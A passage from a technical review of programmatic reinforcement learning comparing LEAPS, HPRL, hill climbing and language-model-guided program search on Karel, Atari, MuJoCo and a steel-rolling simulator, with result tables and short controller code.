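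Since the space doesn't depend on the task, LEAPS trains it once and reuses it. Trivedi and colleagues tested LEAPS on six tasks: StairClimber, CleanHouse, TopOff, FourCorner (put a marker in each corner), Maze (find a marker in a random maze) and Harvester (pick up a marker from every square of a field).

| Task | Neural network, whole grid | Neural network, same senses as the programs | VIPER | Network that writes tokens | LEAPS |
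|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| FourCorner | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| CleanHouse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Harvester | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

LEAPS did best or tied for best on every task except Harvester. Its programs for StairClimber and Maze kept their full return on 100 by 100 grids, though *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* disputes that programs have an inherent advantage there. On three other tasks, people improved the programs by editing a few statements.

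LEAPS scored below 1 on TopOff, although the short program in the first section of this report solves the task perfectly and fits easily within the 45-token limit. LEAPS instead found a program that tops up three markers, the average number in the bottom row. Since the language can express a perfect solution, the shortfall came from the learned program space or the search.

On Harvester, LEAPS produced a plain list of actions. Trivedi and colleagues explain this by saying that the task requires nested loops, one to move along each row and one to move between rows, and that their own hand-written solution is longer and more complex than most of the random training programs. Later results suggest that the task is less demanding. Carvalho and colleagues used another search method in a similar latent space and found a program with a single loop and no nesting that picks up every marker, although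 their robot was allowed up to 10,000 actions.

The 45-token limit also helped to produce loops, because the learned space doesn't by itself make compact programs more likely. When Trivedi and colleagues raised the limit to 100, several programs became long strings of repeated turns and moves that a short loop could have replaced.

### HPRL: composing several programs

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, identified two weaknesses in LEAPS. It can't produce programs much longer or more complex than those it trained on. It also scores each program only by its total return, so a program with a good first half and a bad second half gets no credit for the good half.

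Their method, HPRL, builds a long program from several short ones. A neural network, the meta-policy, receives the state of the grid and outputs a vector. The decoder turns this vector into a program, which runs until it finishes or has taken 100 actions. The meta-policy then receives the reward and the new state and outputs the next vector, repeating until five programs have run. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the meta-policy, which treats each program as a single action. When Liu and colleagues withheld the reward until all five programs had run, learning was slower on both tasks they tried.

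They also changed how the space is learned:

- They trained it on a million random programs instead of 50,000, after removing those that end where they started, repeat themselves or contain actions that cancel out.
- They dropped the trace-matching loss, which brought no significant gain, was unstable and slowed training down.
- They compressed the vectors to 64 numbers, because a meta-policy with fewer outputs is easier to train. With only 16 numbers, the return on CleanHouse fell from 1.00 to 0.47.

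HPRL reached a perfect return on all six tasks. Some of this comes from better training programs, which also raised LEAPS from 0.45 to 0.82 on Harvester. Some may also come from better information, since the meta-policy receives the whole grid, while a Karel program senses only the squares next to the robot.

The comparison also included a baseline that took the best of 1,000 programs drawn at random from the learned space. It solved StairClimber and Maze completely, so success on these two tasks is weak evidence that a search method is good. It scored only 0.05 on CleanHouse and 0.17 on Harvester.

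To test whether HPRL can go beyond its training programs, Liu and colleagues had HPRL and LEAPS imitate the behaviour of long action sequences. HPRL scored 0.60 and LEAPS 0.59 on sequences of 25 actions, but on sequences of 100 actions HPRL scored 0.26 and LEAPS 0.13. HPRL's lead grew with length, but neither method reproduced the long sequences well.

HPRL's published returns aren't strictly comparable with those of other methods, because HPRL discounts the rewards of later programs. In their 2024 paper on search guided by language models, Liu and colleagues, a different team from HPRL's, dealt with this by recording a million of the programs that HPRL's meta-policy tried during training. On the harder tasks, they trained the meta-policy for 5 million steps, running one program per step.

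HPRL policies are also harder to read than LEAPS policies, because a neural network, the meta-policy, chooses each program after receiving the current state. The five programs from one run are each readable, and together they describe that run. But the meta-policy may choose different programs from another starting point, and the reasons for its choices are in its weights rather than in the programs.

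### Programs as the states of a machine

A sequence of five programs is still too short for a task that repeats many times. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Program Machine Policy*, note that earlier methods handled programs of fewer than 120 tokens and tasks of fewer than 400 steps. They built a state machine in which each state, or mode, is a program. When one program finishes, a learned transition function chooses the next one or ends the episode. The same program can run as many times as the task requires.

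The modes come from a learned space like that of LEAPS. The search looks for one program at a time, and each new program should be useful in itself, different from those already found, and able to work alongside them. To encourage variety, Lin and colleagues multiply a candidate's return by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{c}}$$

where $c$ is the highest cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and the vectors found earlier. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A copy of an earlier program therefore keeps 27% of its return and an unrelated program keeps 50%, so the copy must earn almost twice as much to win.

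To find programs that work together, the search puts each candidate into several random sequences with the earlier programs, runs each sequence from start to end, and averages the rewards. A program that only picks up a key might earn little reward by itself, but it scores well if another program can then use the open door.

Reinforcement learning then trains the transition function, a neural network that takes the current state and mode and gives a probability for each possible next mode. Lin and colleagues report that the resulting policies outperformed earlier programmatic methods and deep reinforcement learning on a new set of long Karel tasks, and continued to work on longer versions without further training. *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* presents the same approach in terms of options, the usual reinforcement learning term for skills that last several steps.

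The programs in the machine are readable, but the network that switches between them isn't. Lin and colleagues therefore extract a simpler state machine from the trained network, as a diagram showing which program follows which. This makes the policy as a whole easier to follow than HPRL's. But a person must again read a second model to understand the network that makes the decisions, a step that programmatic policies were supposed to make unnecessary.

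### Hill climbing on the programs themselves

These methods all assume that a learned space is easier to search than the programs themselves. The LEAPS and HPRL papers did not compare their methods with direct search. Carvalho and colleagues made that comparison in 2024.

They used the hill climbing on syntax trees described in the first section, with 250 variants per round. If a climb stopped early, the search restarted from a new random program. They sampled new branches with the same probabilities LEAPS uses to generate its training programs, so both approaches draw on similar programs.

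Carvalho and colleagues ran each search with 32 random seeds, evaluating up to a million programs per run, each from 16 starting states. They also tested cross-entropy beam search, an improved search of the learned space. The original method averages the best vectors into a single centre, which may represent a bad program even if it lies between two good ones. Beam search keeps the 16 best vectors separate and generates new ones around each.

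HPRL, beam search and hill climbing all achieved perfect returns on the original six tasks. The table shows the four harder tasks that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. DoorKey is the task with a key and two rooms. In OneStroke, the robot must visit every square exactly once. In Seeder, it must put one marker on every square, and in Snake, it must collect 20 markers one by one while its growing body gets in the way.

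| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search in the learned space | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing did best or tied for best on all ten tasks. On DoorKey, the searches of the learned space typically stopped at 0.50, the reward for picking up the key. The best of 1,000 random programs had already earned 0.50 in the 2023 experiments.

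The returns in the LEAPS and HPRL columns come from earlier papers, and the conditions weren't identical. Carvalho and colleagues allowed 10,000 actions per episode, while HPRL's five programs could take at most 500 in total. This difference could affect the returns on a long task such as Snake. The comparison with beam search is more reliable because Carvalho and colleagues ran both methods under the same conditions. They also reran the cross-entropy method and got results close to the published ones.

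Some of the weakness of LEAPS was due to its search method. Replacing that method with beam search, in a space of the same kind, raised the return on Seeder from 0.51 to 1.00 but made almost no difference on DoorKey and Snake.

Hill climbing also takes less compute. Generating one variant of a program took 0.0021 seconds, compared with 0.0293 seconds for decoding one from the learned space. For a million programs, that comes to 35 minutes against about eight hours, not counting the time to run them. The learned space also has to be trained before it can be searched.

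### Why the learned space was harder to search

The learned space was supposed to have better locality, so that neighbouring programs behave more alike. Carvalho and colleagues measured this in both spaces. They took 1,000 random programs, changed each up to ten times in a row, and compared the robot's actions before and after the changes on 32 random maps. They scored similarity as the share of the run before the actions first differed, which is essentially the measure LEAPS trains on.

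Direct edits to the syntax tree had about the same locality as steps in the learned space, which LEAPS trains with three losses to achieve this property. With very small steps, the learned space scored higher, but mainly because many of the new vectors decoded into exactly the same program, which does not help a search.

Similar locality can't explain the difference in returns, so Carvalho and colleagues examined local maxima. They ran the same hill-climbing algorithm in both spaces from 10,000 random starting points per task, without restarts, and measured the convergence rate, which is the share of runs that reached a given return. Searching the programs directly was never worse than searching the learned space, and was often much better. This held for most target returns, and when the algorithm evaluated 10 or 1,000 neighbours per step instead of 250.

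Hill climbing can still get stuck often, despite this measurement. On DoorKey and Snake, only a tiny share of the starting points led to a return above 0.5. Hill climbing succeeds on these tasks because it can restart many times. A climb that stops after four rounds of 250 variants uses 1,000 evaluations, so the budget allows a thousand climbs. With that many attempts, a method can do well even if each climb has a very low chance of success, provided the chance isn't zero. In the learned space, none of the 10,000 climbs on DoorKey reached a return above 0.5.

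Carvalho and colleagues showed that the learned space contains good programs for DoorKey, although searches that started from random points failed to reach them. They took a program with a return of 0.94, found by direct search, and encoded it as a vector. Decoding the vector gave a different program with a return of −0.5, so the space had not preserved the original. But a hill climb from that vector, with 1,000 neighbours per step, led to a program with a return of 0.72.

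Two further checks support the main result. Giving each method the other's starting programs made little difference, so the starting programs don't explain hill climbing's advantage. And in a stricter version of Karel, where any invalid action such as walking into a wall ends the episode, hill climbing's lead grew. Hill climbing needs no prior training, but the learned space came from runs in the ordinary version, where invalid actions are harmless, and Carvalho and colleagues suspect that this mismatch widened the gap.

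### What the comparison leaves open

LEAPS in 2021 and HPRL in 2023 were not compared with direct editing of syntax trees, a simple method that genetic programming had used since the early 1990s. Much of their success, which looked like evidence for learned program spaces, may have come from the Karel language, the size limits and the large number of programs tried.

The result applies to one way of learning a space, for one small language. Carvalho suggests that a learned space could help by compressing the programs, so that there are fewer to search, or by arranging them so that the return guides the search towards good ones. The spaces of LEAPS and HPRL apparently do neither well enough. A space trained on programs that solve tasks, rather than on random ones, might do better, and so might a space for a richer language in which random edits seldom produce anything useful. Carvalho and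 colleagues did not test either of these, or the state machines of Lin and colleagues, whose method for combining programs could in principle use programs found by direct search.

Hill climbing also only partly solved DoorKey and Snake, and researchers have since tried to guide the direct search, for example with language models in LLM-GS. The number of runs it needs would be a greater obstacle outside a simulator. A million evaluations from 16 starting states each means 16 million runs. Karel can simulate these quickly, but a physical robot would take about 30 years at a minute per run.

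## 2024 to 2026: Language models write the program

Hill climbing on Karel programs starts from random programs, most of which do nothing useful. A human programmer would write a much better starting program after reading a description of the task. From 2024 onwards, several groups used large language models to do this. The model supplies candidate programs, as grammars, neural teachers and learned program spaces did in earlier methods, and these methods still select programs by their return.

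### LLM-GS: Karel programs by way of Python

LLM-GS (large language model-guided search) is the method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. Language models have seen a great deal of Python and very little code in the research version of Karel, so the method asks for Python first:

1. One prompt describes Karel's world, its actions and its perceptions, and forbids Python features that Karel lacks, such as variables. A second prompt gives the map, starting position, goal and reward of the task.
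2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a short Python program and translates it into Karel. A simple converter also translates the Python, and a clean-up step fixes common slips such as missing brackets.
3. LLM-GS runs each program on 32 maps. If no program is perfect, it sorts them by return.
4. Hill climbing starts from the best program, then from the next, until it finds a perfect one or has tried a million.

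The number of neighbours $k$ that hill climbing draws at each step grows with the number of programs tried so far, $n$:

$$\log_2 k = (1-r)\log_2 32 + r\log_2 2048, \qquad r = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\Big(\frac{2\log n}{\log 10^6} - 1\Big)\right)\right]$$

$k$ starts at 32 and grows to 256 after a thousand programs and about 1,550 after a hundred thousand. The idea is that a good first guess may need only a few small edits, so a wide search is worthwhile only if those fail. With a fixed $k$, 32 worked best on CleanHouse and 2,048 on DoorKey, while the growing $k$ did well on both. The exact formula doesn't seem to matter, since eight variants of it performed about equally well.

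The next table shows the share of the model's programs that were valid Karel and the return of the best one, before any search and averaged over eight seeds.

| Task | Valid, written directly in Karel | Best return | Valid, by way of Python | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 45% | 0.75 | 89% | 1.00 |
| Maze | 58% | 0.88 | 92% | 0.98 |
| FourCorner | 93% | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 95% | 1.00 | 96% | 1.00 |
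| Harvester | 80% | 0.98 | 80% | 0.95 |
| CleanHouse | 76% | 0.36 | 85% | 0.29 |
| DoorKey | 76% | 0.55 | 95% | 0.63 |
| OneStroke | 86% | 0.74 | 95% | 0.83 |
| Seeder | 88% | 0.66 | 75% | 0.90 |
| Snake | 30% | 0.09 | 99% | 0.09 |

Five of the six original Karel tasks therefore needed little or no search. LEAPS had scored 0.45 on both FourCorner and Harvester after training a program space to search.

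DoorKey shows how a mediocre first guess can still help. This is one of the model's programs, in the notation of the first section with an `else` added:

```
run {
  while (noMarkersPresent) { if (frontIsClear) { move } else { turnLeft } } ;
  pickMarker ; turnLeft ;
  while (noMarkersPresent) { if (frontIsClear) { move } else { turnLeft } } ;
  putMarker
}
```

The robot walks until it meets a wall and then turns left, so it circles the edge of the room and can miss a marker in the middle. But the program already has separate stages for the key and the goal. Programs that only pick up the key tend to get stuck at a return of 0.5, whereas any edit to this program that makes the robot search a room more thoroughly can raise the return at once. LLM-GS solved DoorKey within about 500,000 programs, while none of the older methods had reliably solved it after a million.

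By the end of the search, LLM-GS was significantly ahead of plain hill climbing on eight of the ten tasks, all except Harvester and CleanHouse. The relative saving is large, but evaluating half a million programs on 32 maps each still takes 16 million runs.

Liu and colleagues also made up two tasks. In PathFollow, the robot collects a jagged line of markers without straying from it, and in WallAvoider it puts one marker on every square that doesn't touch a wall. They changed only the task description, and LLM-GS again found better programs than hill climbing, in fewer trials. It also needed fewer trials on three tasks in Minigrid, a grid world with doors, balls, boxes and lava, but they first had to design a new language and rewrite the prompts, which takes someone who knows the domain.

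They also tried leaving out the search and asking the model to improve its own DoorKey programs over five rounds of 32 programs. Some prompts included the returns or a step-by-step record of what the robot did. The gains levelled off within two rounds, but the trial was small, with 160 programs compared with hundreds of thousands for hill climbing. In one example, a record of the robot's steps helped the model raise a program's return from 0.50 to 0.64, and a record that also marked the line being executed helped raise it to 0.81.

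### InnateCoder: keeping the useful pieces

*InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) bases its search on the idea that a failing program may contain a loop that works. The system requests 100 Karel programs from a language model and then never calls the model again.

The system cuts each program at every branch of its syntax tree. The DoorKey program above would yield the whole program, the two search loops, the `if` inside them, pairs such as `pickMarker ; turnLeft`, and single actions. Each piece is an option, a skill that can last several steps. The system discards conditions because they can't act. Many pieces behave alike, so the system collects 300 to 700 states, records which action each piece would take in each state, and keeps one piece for each distinct list of actions.

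Hill climbing then draws 1,000 neighbours per step. 40% of the time it replaces a branch with random code, as before. Otherwise it inserts a stored piece that the grammar allows at that point. One edit can therefore add a complete, working loop, which random code would rarely produce.

The extended version of *InnateCoder* (2025) reports returns after 100,000 episodes in the stricter version of Karel, where bumping into a wall ends the run. The table omits four tasks, which all three methods solved.

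| Task | Hill climbing | HPRL | InnateCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvester | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.59 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| OneStroke | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Seeder | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Snake | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

On DoorKey, InnateCoder got no further than the key. LLM-GS got further, but in the easier version of Karel and with far more runs, so these results don't show which method is better.

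The best program the language model wrote by itself did poorly on every task. That is surprising after the results of LLM-GS, though the stricter rules may explain some of it. The quality of the pieces mattered more than the quality of whole programs. Replacing GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5 made no significant difference in MicroRTS, the other test domain. Pieces cut from random programs also helped on some Karel tasks, but in MicroRTS they made the search worse than using no pieces.

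MicroRTS is a small real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and attack each other. Programs in its policy language loop over the player's units and give them orders such as "harvest" or "attack the closest enemy". Llama 3.1 wrote one weak program that still contained a sensible rule for training up to five workers first, and strong programs contain similar lines. In tests on one map, a library of 5,000 program pieces gave better results than one of 1,400, but a library of 30,000 gave no further gain.

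Moraes and colleagues played nine of their programs against the winners of three MicroRTS competitions. The winning rates below are averages over four maps and count a draw as half a win.

| Source of the pieces | Against COAC (written by people) | Against Mayari (written by people) | Against RAISocketAI (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% |
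| Both | 70% | 46% | 73% |

These programs are competitive, but the rates vary widely from row to row. Moraes and colleagues point out that their programs had trained only against other programs in the same language, a restriction that doesn't apply to the competition winners. On one map, InnateCoder also won more than 70% of its matches against networks trained with PPO for the same 300 million steps. The PPO training took about three days with a graphics processor, while InnateCoder took under 36 hours on a single ordinary processor.

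### EvoControl: evolving a Python function

The designed language may be unnecessary if a language model is writing Python anyway. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Lunar Lander with a system called EvoControl. It keeps a population of ten Python functions, each of which maps the spacecraft's eight readings to one of four engine commands. GPT-4o writes the first functions, then repeatedly alters or combines the better ones.

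The feedback in the prompt made a large difference. With about 45 calls to the model, two methods that mainly show it earlier programs averaged returns of 9 and 6. A third method, which adds statistics about the landings, descriptions of what went wrong and hints about the task, averaged 67.

A longer run of the third method, with 200 calls, produced a 59-line policy with an average return of 143.6. PPO scored 214 after about the same number of simulation steps. Guo and colleagues put more weight on the success rate, the share of episodes that return at least 200, where the program beat PPO by 70% to 60%. Each fitness score is based on ten episodes, and if the success rates are too, the program succeeded in just one more episode than PPO. PPO also wasn't trained very well here. In the DiPRL experiments, a network scored 283 on Lunar Lander, and a program trained with gradients scored 260.

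The policy is easy to follow. In a simplified excerpt, the main engine fires when the craft falls faster than 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 in the middle range, and 0.2 near the ground. The side engines fire when the craft tilts or drifts. Every test compares a single reading with a constant, so this part of the policy is a decision tree, which VIPER's one-line grammar could already express.

### Code to Control: a Pong program in seven calls

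*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a wider range of tasks. For Atari games, the model (Claude Haiku 4.5) receives the available actions and a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and velocities. It writes a Python controller, which plays one episode. The model then receives the score and part of the record of play, and revises the controller. After 20 episodes, the system keeps the best-scoring version. In these games the model sets the controller's numerical constants as well as its structure.

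In Pong, one controller steered the paddle towards the ball's present height and held still within 8 pixels of it. It lost by 8 points, and the record of play showed the paddle arriving late again and again. The model's next version aims at where the ball will be:

```
predicted_ball_y = ball.y + ball.dy * 5
if player.y < predicted_ball_y - 4:    return "down"
elif player.y > predicted_ball_y + 4:  return "up"
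else:                                  return "noop"
```

Suppose the paddle is at height 96 and the ball is at 100, moving down by 3 pixels per tick (heights increase downwards). The old controller holds still because the gap is only 4 pixels. The new one aims for 100 + 5 × 3 = 115 and starts moving down. It won its first game by 18 points, out of a possible 21, after seven calls to the model and 25,312 steps of play.

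The model had a hint from the standard prompt, which includes advice to use velocities to anticipate what will happen and a warning that a policy based on current positions will act too late. The revision is therefore less impressive as a discovery, but it shows the model applying general advice at the right moment after seeing a failure.

Most revisions score below the best controller found earlier in the same run. This happened in 72% of 360 Atari episodes, and the best controller typically appeared in episode 5 of 20, so it is essential to keep the best version.

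The controllers beat PPO trained for 100,000 steps on all six Atari games tested. PPO trained for 20 million steps beat them on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but lost on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The controllers needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games. They also choose an action in about 11 microseconds, compared with 77 for PPO.

Each score is the median, over three runs, of the best single episode in the run, which overstates how well a controller usually plays. If 20 equally good controllers play one game each, and luck alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 100 points, the highest will be about 187 points above the true average. Scoring by the best episode would favour PPO even more if it covered all of PPO's training games, so it doesn't necessarily make the comparison unfair. Testing each final controller on a fresh set of games would have avoided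 this problem. The object list is another advantage over any player that has to find the ball in the raw image.

### Flappy Bird and walking robots

In Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. All three final controllers could fly for the full 20,000 steps of the test. Writing one took about 21,000 steps of play, while PPO needed 2 million. Ahmed and colleagues then changed the physics without asking the model for new code. The unchanged controllers survived stronger gravity, air drag and narrower gaps. In three of five cases where a controller failed, a search over its constants alone restored full survival. The search could not fix a controller when gravity pointed upwards, because that requires different logic.

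For robots in the MuJoCo simulator, the model no longer writes a controller. It sees 40 random movements and writes 14 features φ, such as the robot's forward speed, the sum of its back-leg angles or a sine wave that keeps time. The policy is

$$\pi(o,t) = \text{clip}\big(W\,\hat\varphi(o,t)\big)$$

where $o$ is the observation, $t$ the time step, $\hat\varphi$ the features rescaled to a common range, and $W$ a table of weights. "Clip" keeps the forces within the permitted range. A random search nudges all the weights and moves in the directions that raise the return. The half-cheetah has six motors, so $W$ contains 84 numbers. A person can read what each feature measures, but how the robot runs depends on the weights.

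The table compares the results with those of two kinds of planner, one using a simulator that a language model wrote and the other using the true simulator. The last column repeats the results for Orfanos and Lelis's 32-unit networks. These came from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

| Task | Code to Control | Best planner with a written simulator | Planner with the true simulator | Small network |
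|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,959 | −69 | 893 | 11,428 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 335 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 229 | 3,749 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 448 | 1,305 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | 318 | 271 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 1,861 | – |

Code to Control beat planners that used written simulators on nine of ten MuJoCo tasks, but those planners barely moved some of the robots. It wasn't compared with a well-trained neural policy on these tasks, and Ahmed and colleagues say they made no matched comparison of how much practice each method needed. The earlier results suggest that even small networks do several times better, except on Swimmer.

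Some of the returns come from staying upright rather than walking. Humanoid, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant give a reward for every time step on which the robot stays up. The Humanoid controller collected 512 points this way and ended 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The Hopper controller moved 1.46 metres in 1,000 time steps. On half-cheetah, which has no such bonus, the robot ran 213 metres.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the robot controllers. The random search comes from Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), who found that it could compete with reinforcement learning when fitting simple linear policies. Running the same search on the raw sensor readings, without the model's features, would be the natural check, but the reported comparisons don't include it.

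### Hot rolling: when to restart, and why four programs beat one

All these methods depend on luck. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) studied its effect by running the same kind of search 52 times. The policy controls a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner in several passes. Before each pass, the policy chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The return is higher for the right grain size and temperature, and for efficient use of the mill.

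In each iteration, the model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly all runs) proposes three strategies in words, picks one and writes it in Python. The simulator tests the program on eight jobs and returns its results for each part of the reward. A simple hand-written controller scored 41.0. The best program from all 730 iterations scored 55.5, and only one of the 52 runs found it.

Half of the runs produced their best program by the fourth iteration. During roughly the first four iterations, a fresh start gains more than a single further refinement. But refinements build on one another, so Siboni and colleagues compared ways of dividing a whole budget of iterations. With 40 iterations, 40 separate first attempts would reach about 36, while the best mix of longer runs would reach about 45. Runs of 10 to 20 iterations did about as well as any mix, and runs longer than that wasted effort.

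Someone facing a new task can't know the right length in advance. A schedule that Michael Luby and colleagues devised in 1993 gets round this by mixing many short runs with a few long ones. In units of five iterations, the first seven runs last 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10 and 20 iterations. Siboni and colleagues used their records to estimate how long different schedules would take to reach a score of 50:

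| Schedule | Expected iterations |
|---|---|
| Restart every 19 iterations (best choice in hindsight) | 76 |
| Luby schedule, unit of 5 | 111 |
| Restart every 30 iterations | 140 |
| Luby schedule, unit of 1 | 214 |

One real campaign with the unit of 5 reached 51.6 in 160 iterations. Showing later runs the best earlier programs raised the typical run's result from 34.4 to 43.2 but lowered the best result to 48.3. There was only one campaign of each kind, so this could be chance, but the examples may also have discouraged new ideas. The model already tended to return to standard steel-making strategies. When it was told to try something radically different, three of its four attempts in one run failed badly, scoring from −80 to −89.

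The runs leave behind many programs with different strengths, and since a simulated job takes less than a second, the mill could try several on each new job and use the best. Siboni and colleagues build such a portfolio greedily. They start with the program that has the highest average, then keep adding the one that most improves the best score per job. An invented example with two kinds of job shows why the average alone is a poor guide:

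| Program | Thick slabs | Thin slabs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 65 | 55 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 75 | 57.5 |

A with B gives 70 and 55, an average of 62.5. A with C gives 70 and 75, an average of 72.5, although C is the worst program overall.

On real test jobs not used in the selection, a portfolio of four programs from the most successful run averaged 64.7, compared with 60.6 for the best single program. For a pool from the Luby campaign, the figures were 61.7 and 53.3. The difference was clearest on 42 jobs outside the range used in the search, where the best single program stalled on five (a later section explains why). The portfolio from the same pool failed on one, and the portfolio from the Luby pool completed them all.

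Part of this advantage comes from trying four programs and keeping the best result, which requires an accurate simulator when the programs are used. A car racing on an unfamiliar track can't drive four laps and count only the fastest. Interpreting a portfolio also means reading four programs instead of one.

### Did the models already know the answers?

A language model might have seen solutions to a benchmark during training, so Liu and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They note that nobody had published perfect programs for the four harder Karel tasks before 2024, and that their model's knowledge ended in December 2023. They also gave the model the titles of the papers that introduced the ten tasks and asked it to describe the tasks, and it described only the maze correctly. Finally, they invented two new tasks, and LLM-GS worked on both.

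The second check is weak, because a model can fail to list a set of tasks and still reproduce a solution to one of them. The returns in the first table are better evidence against memorisation. Before any search, the model scored 0.90 on Seeder, which had no published solution, and 0.29 on CleanHouse, which had been in the literature since 2021. If the model had memorised answers, it would probably have scored higher on CleanHouse than on Seeder.

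The models may still have drawn on general knowledge of the tasks. Karel is a teaching language, and when the model guessed at the ten tasks, it listed typical classroom exercises such as getting round hurdles. Pong and Flappy Bird are among the games that hobby programmers write most often. The prompt in Code to Control doesn't explain the rules, but a model could easily recognise the game from the object names it gives, `ball`, `player`, `bird` and `pipe`. The hot-rolling prompt even includes the simulator's source code and a summary of the metallurgy.

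Using such knowledge is legitimate, since supplying it is the reason for involving a language model, but it limits what can be predicted from the results. A stricter test would give the objects meaningless names or reverse a rule of the game before the model writes anything. In InnateCoder's Karel tests, a vague prompt that didn't state how to earn the reward led to clearly worse results on Seeder and Snake but made no significant difference on the other tasks. This suggests that the pieces of code depend only partly on the model knowing the task. For a machine that nobody has written about, the model's first guesses could be much worse.

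### Python against a small language

A designed language used to keep the search small, ensure that every candidate was a valid program, and limit policies to constructs that people and provers could handle.

Language models have largely taken over the first two. They don't need a small grammar to find plausible programs, and every controller in the Atari experiments ran without crashing. Python can also express things that Karel can't, such as variables and growing lists. This matters for SparseMaze, a task discussed in the next section. Researchers used FunSearch on it, another system that evolves code with a language model.

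The third job is harder to replace. Siboni and colleagues wrote a translator that turns Python policies into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. It supports arithmetic and `if` statements, but not array operations or calls to helper functions. One property they wanted to check was that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. All 174 programs in their two pools used an array to choose the reduction, so the researchers couldn't use the translator to check this property for any of them and relied on random tests instead. One program also kept hidden state in a global variable, so its next action depended on more than its visible inputs. A language without arrays or global variables would prevent both problems.

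Python also allows redundant code. The best hot-rolling program contains a branch that can never run, and several `if` statements in the Flappy Bird controller return "noop" whether or not their condition holds. A grammar doesn't prevent redundant code, but size limits like those on Karel programs leave less room for it.

All of these groups restricted Python. LLM-GS bans every feature that Karel lacks. EvoControl removes many of Python's built-in functions, Code to Control allows programs to import only the `math` module, and the hot-rolling programs may use only `math` and `numpy`. The finished policies often use even less of the language. The Pong controller makes two comparisons, each between a weighted sum and a constant, which fits the grammar that Qiu and Zhu used in 2022. A designer could therefore let the model write Python and accept only programs within a small, checkable subset,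 much as LLM-GS already does for Karel.

These methods still need human design work. For Atari, people had to build the software that turns the screen into objects with velocities and write the advice about anticipating their movement. In the 2018 racing experiments, the designer's knowledge went into a sketch made of PID controllers. With language models, it goes into the observations and the prompt, where it is easier to write down but also easier to overlook when judging what the method found by itself.

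## Do programs generalise better than neural networks?

The Flappy Bird controllers that survived stronger gravity are a recent example used to support an old claim that programs keep working in settings that differ systematically from those met in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation. In 2024, Carvalho and colleagues repeated that programs tend to be better at this than neural networks. A year later one of them, Levi Lelis, co-wrote the paper by Rajabpour and colleagues that disputes much of the evidence.

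### Unseen tracks and larger grids

The first evidence came from racing experiments in 2018. Verma and colleagues trained driving policies on one track and ran them, without further training, on two others of comparable difficulty.

| Trained on | Tested on | Neural driver | NDPS program, lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
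| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The network drove farther than a full lap of Aalborg before it crashed on Ruudskogen, so it hadn't simply memorised its training track. But the programs consist of a few gains, targets and thresholds, which can store very little about a particular track. The program trained on CG-Speedway-1 lapped E-Road faster than the median NDPS program trained on E-Road in the 2019 experiments.

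In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues searched for LEAPS programs on Karel grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares, then tested them on grids of 100 by 100. Each cell below gives the return on the small grid, then on the large one.

| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | FourCorner | TopOff | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
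| Recurrent network, same senses | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| VIPER tree | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.69 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.51 → 0.04 |
| Convolutional network, whole grid | 1.00 → −0.20 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.46 → 0.02 |

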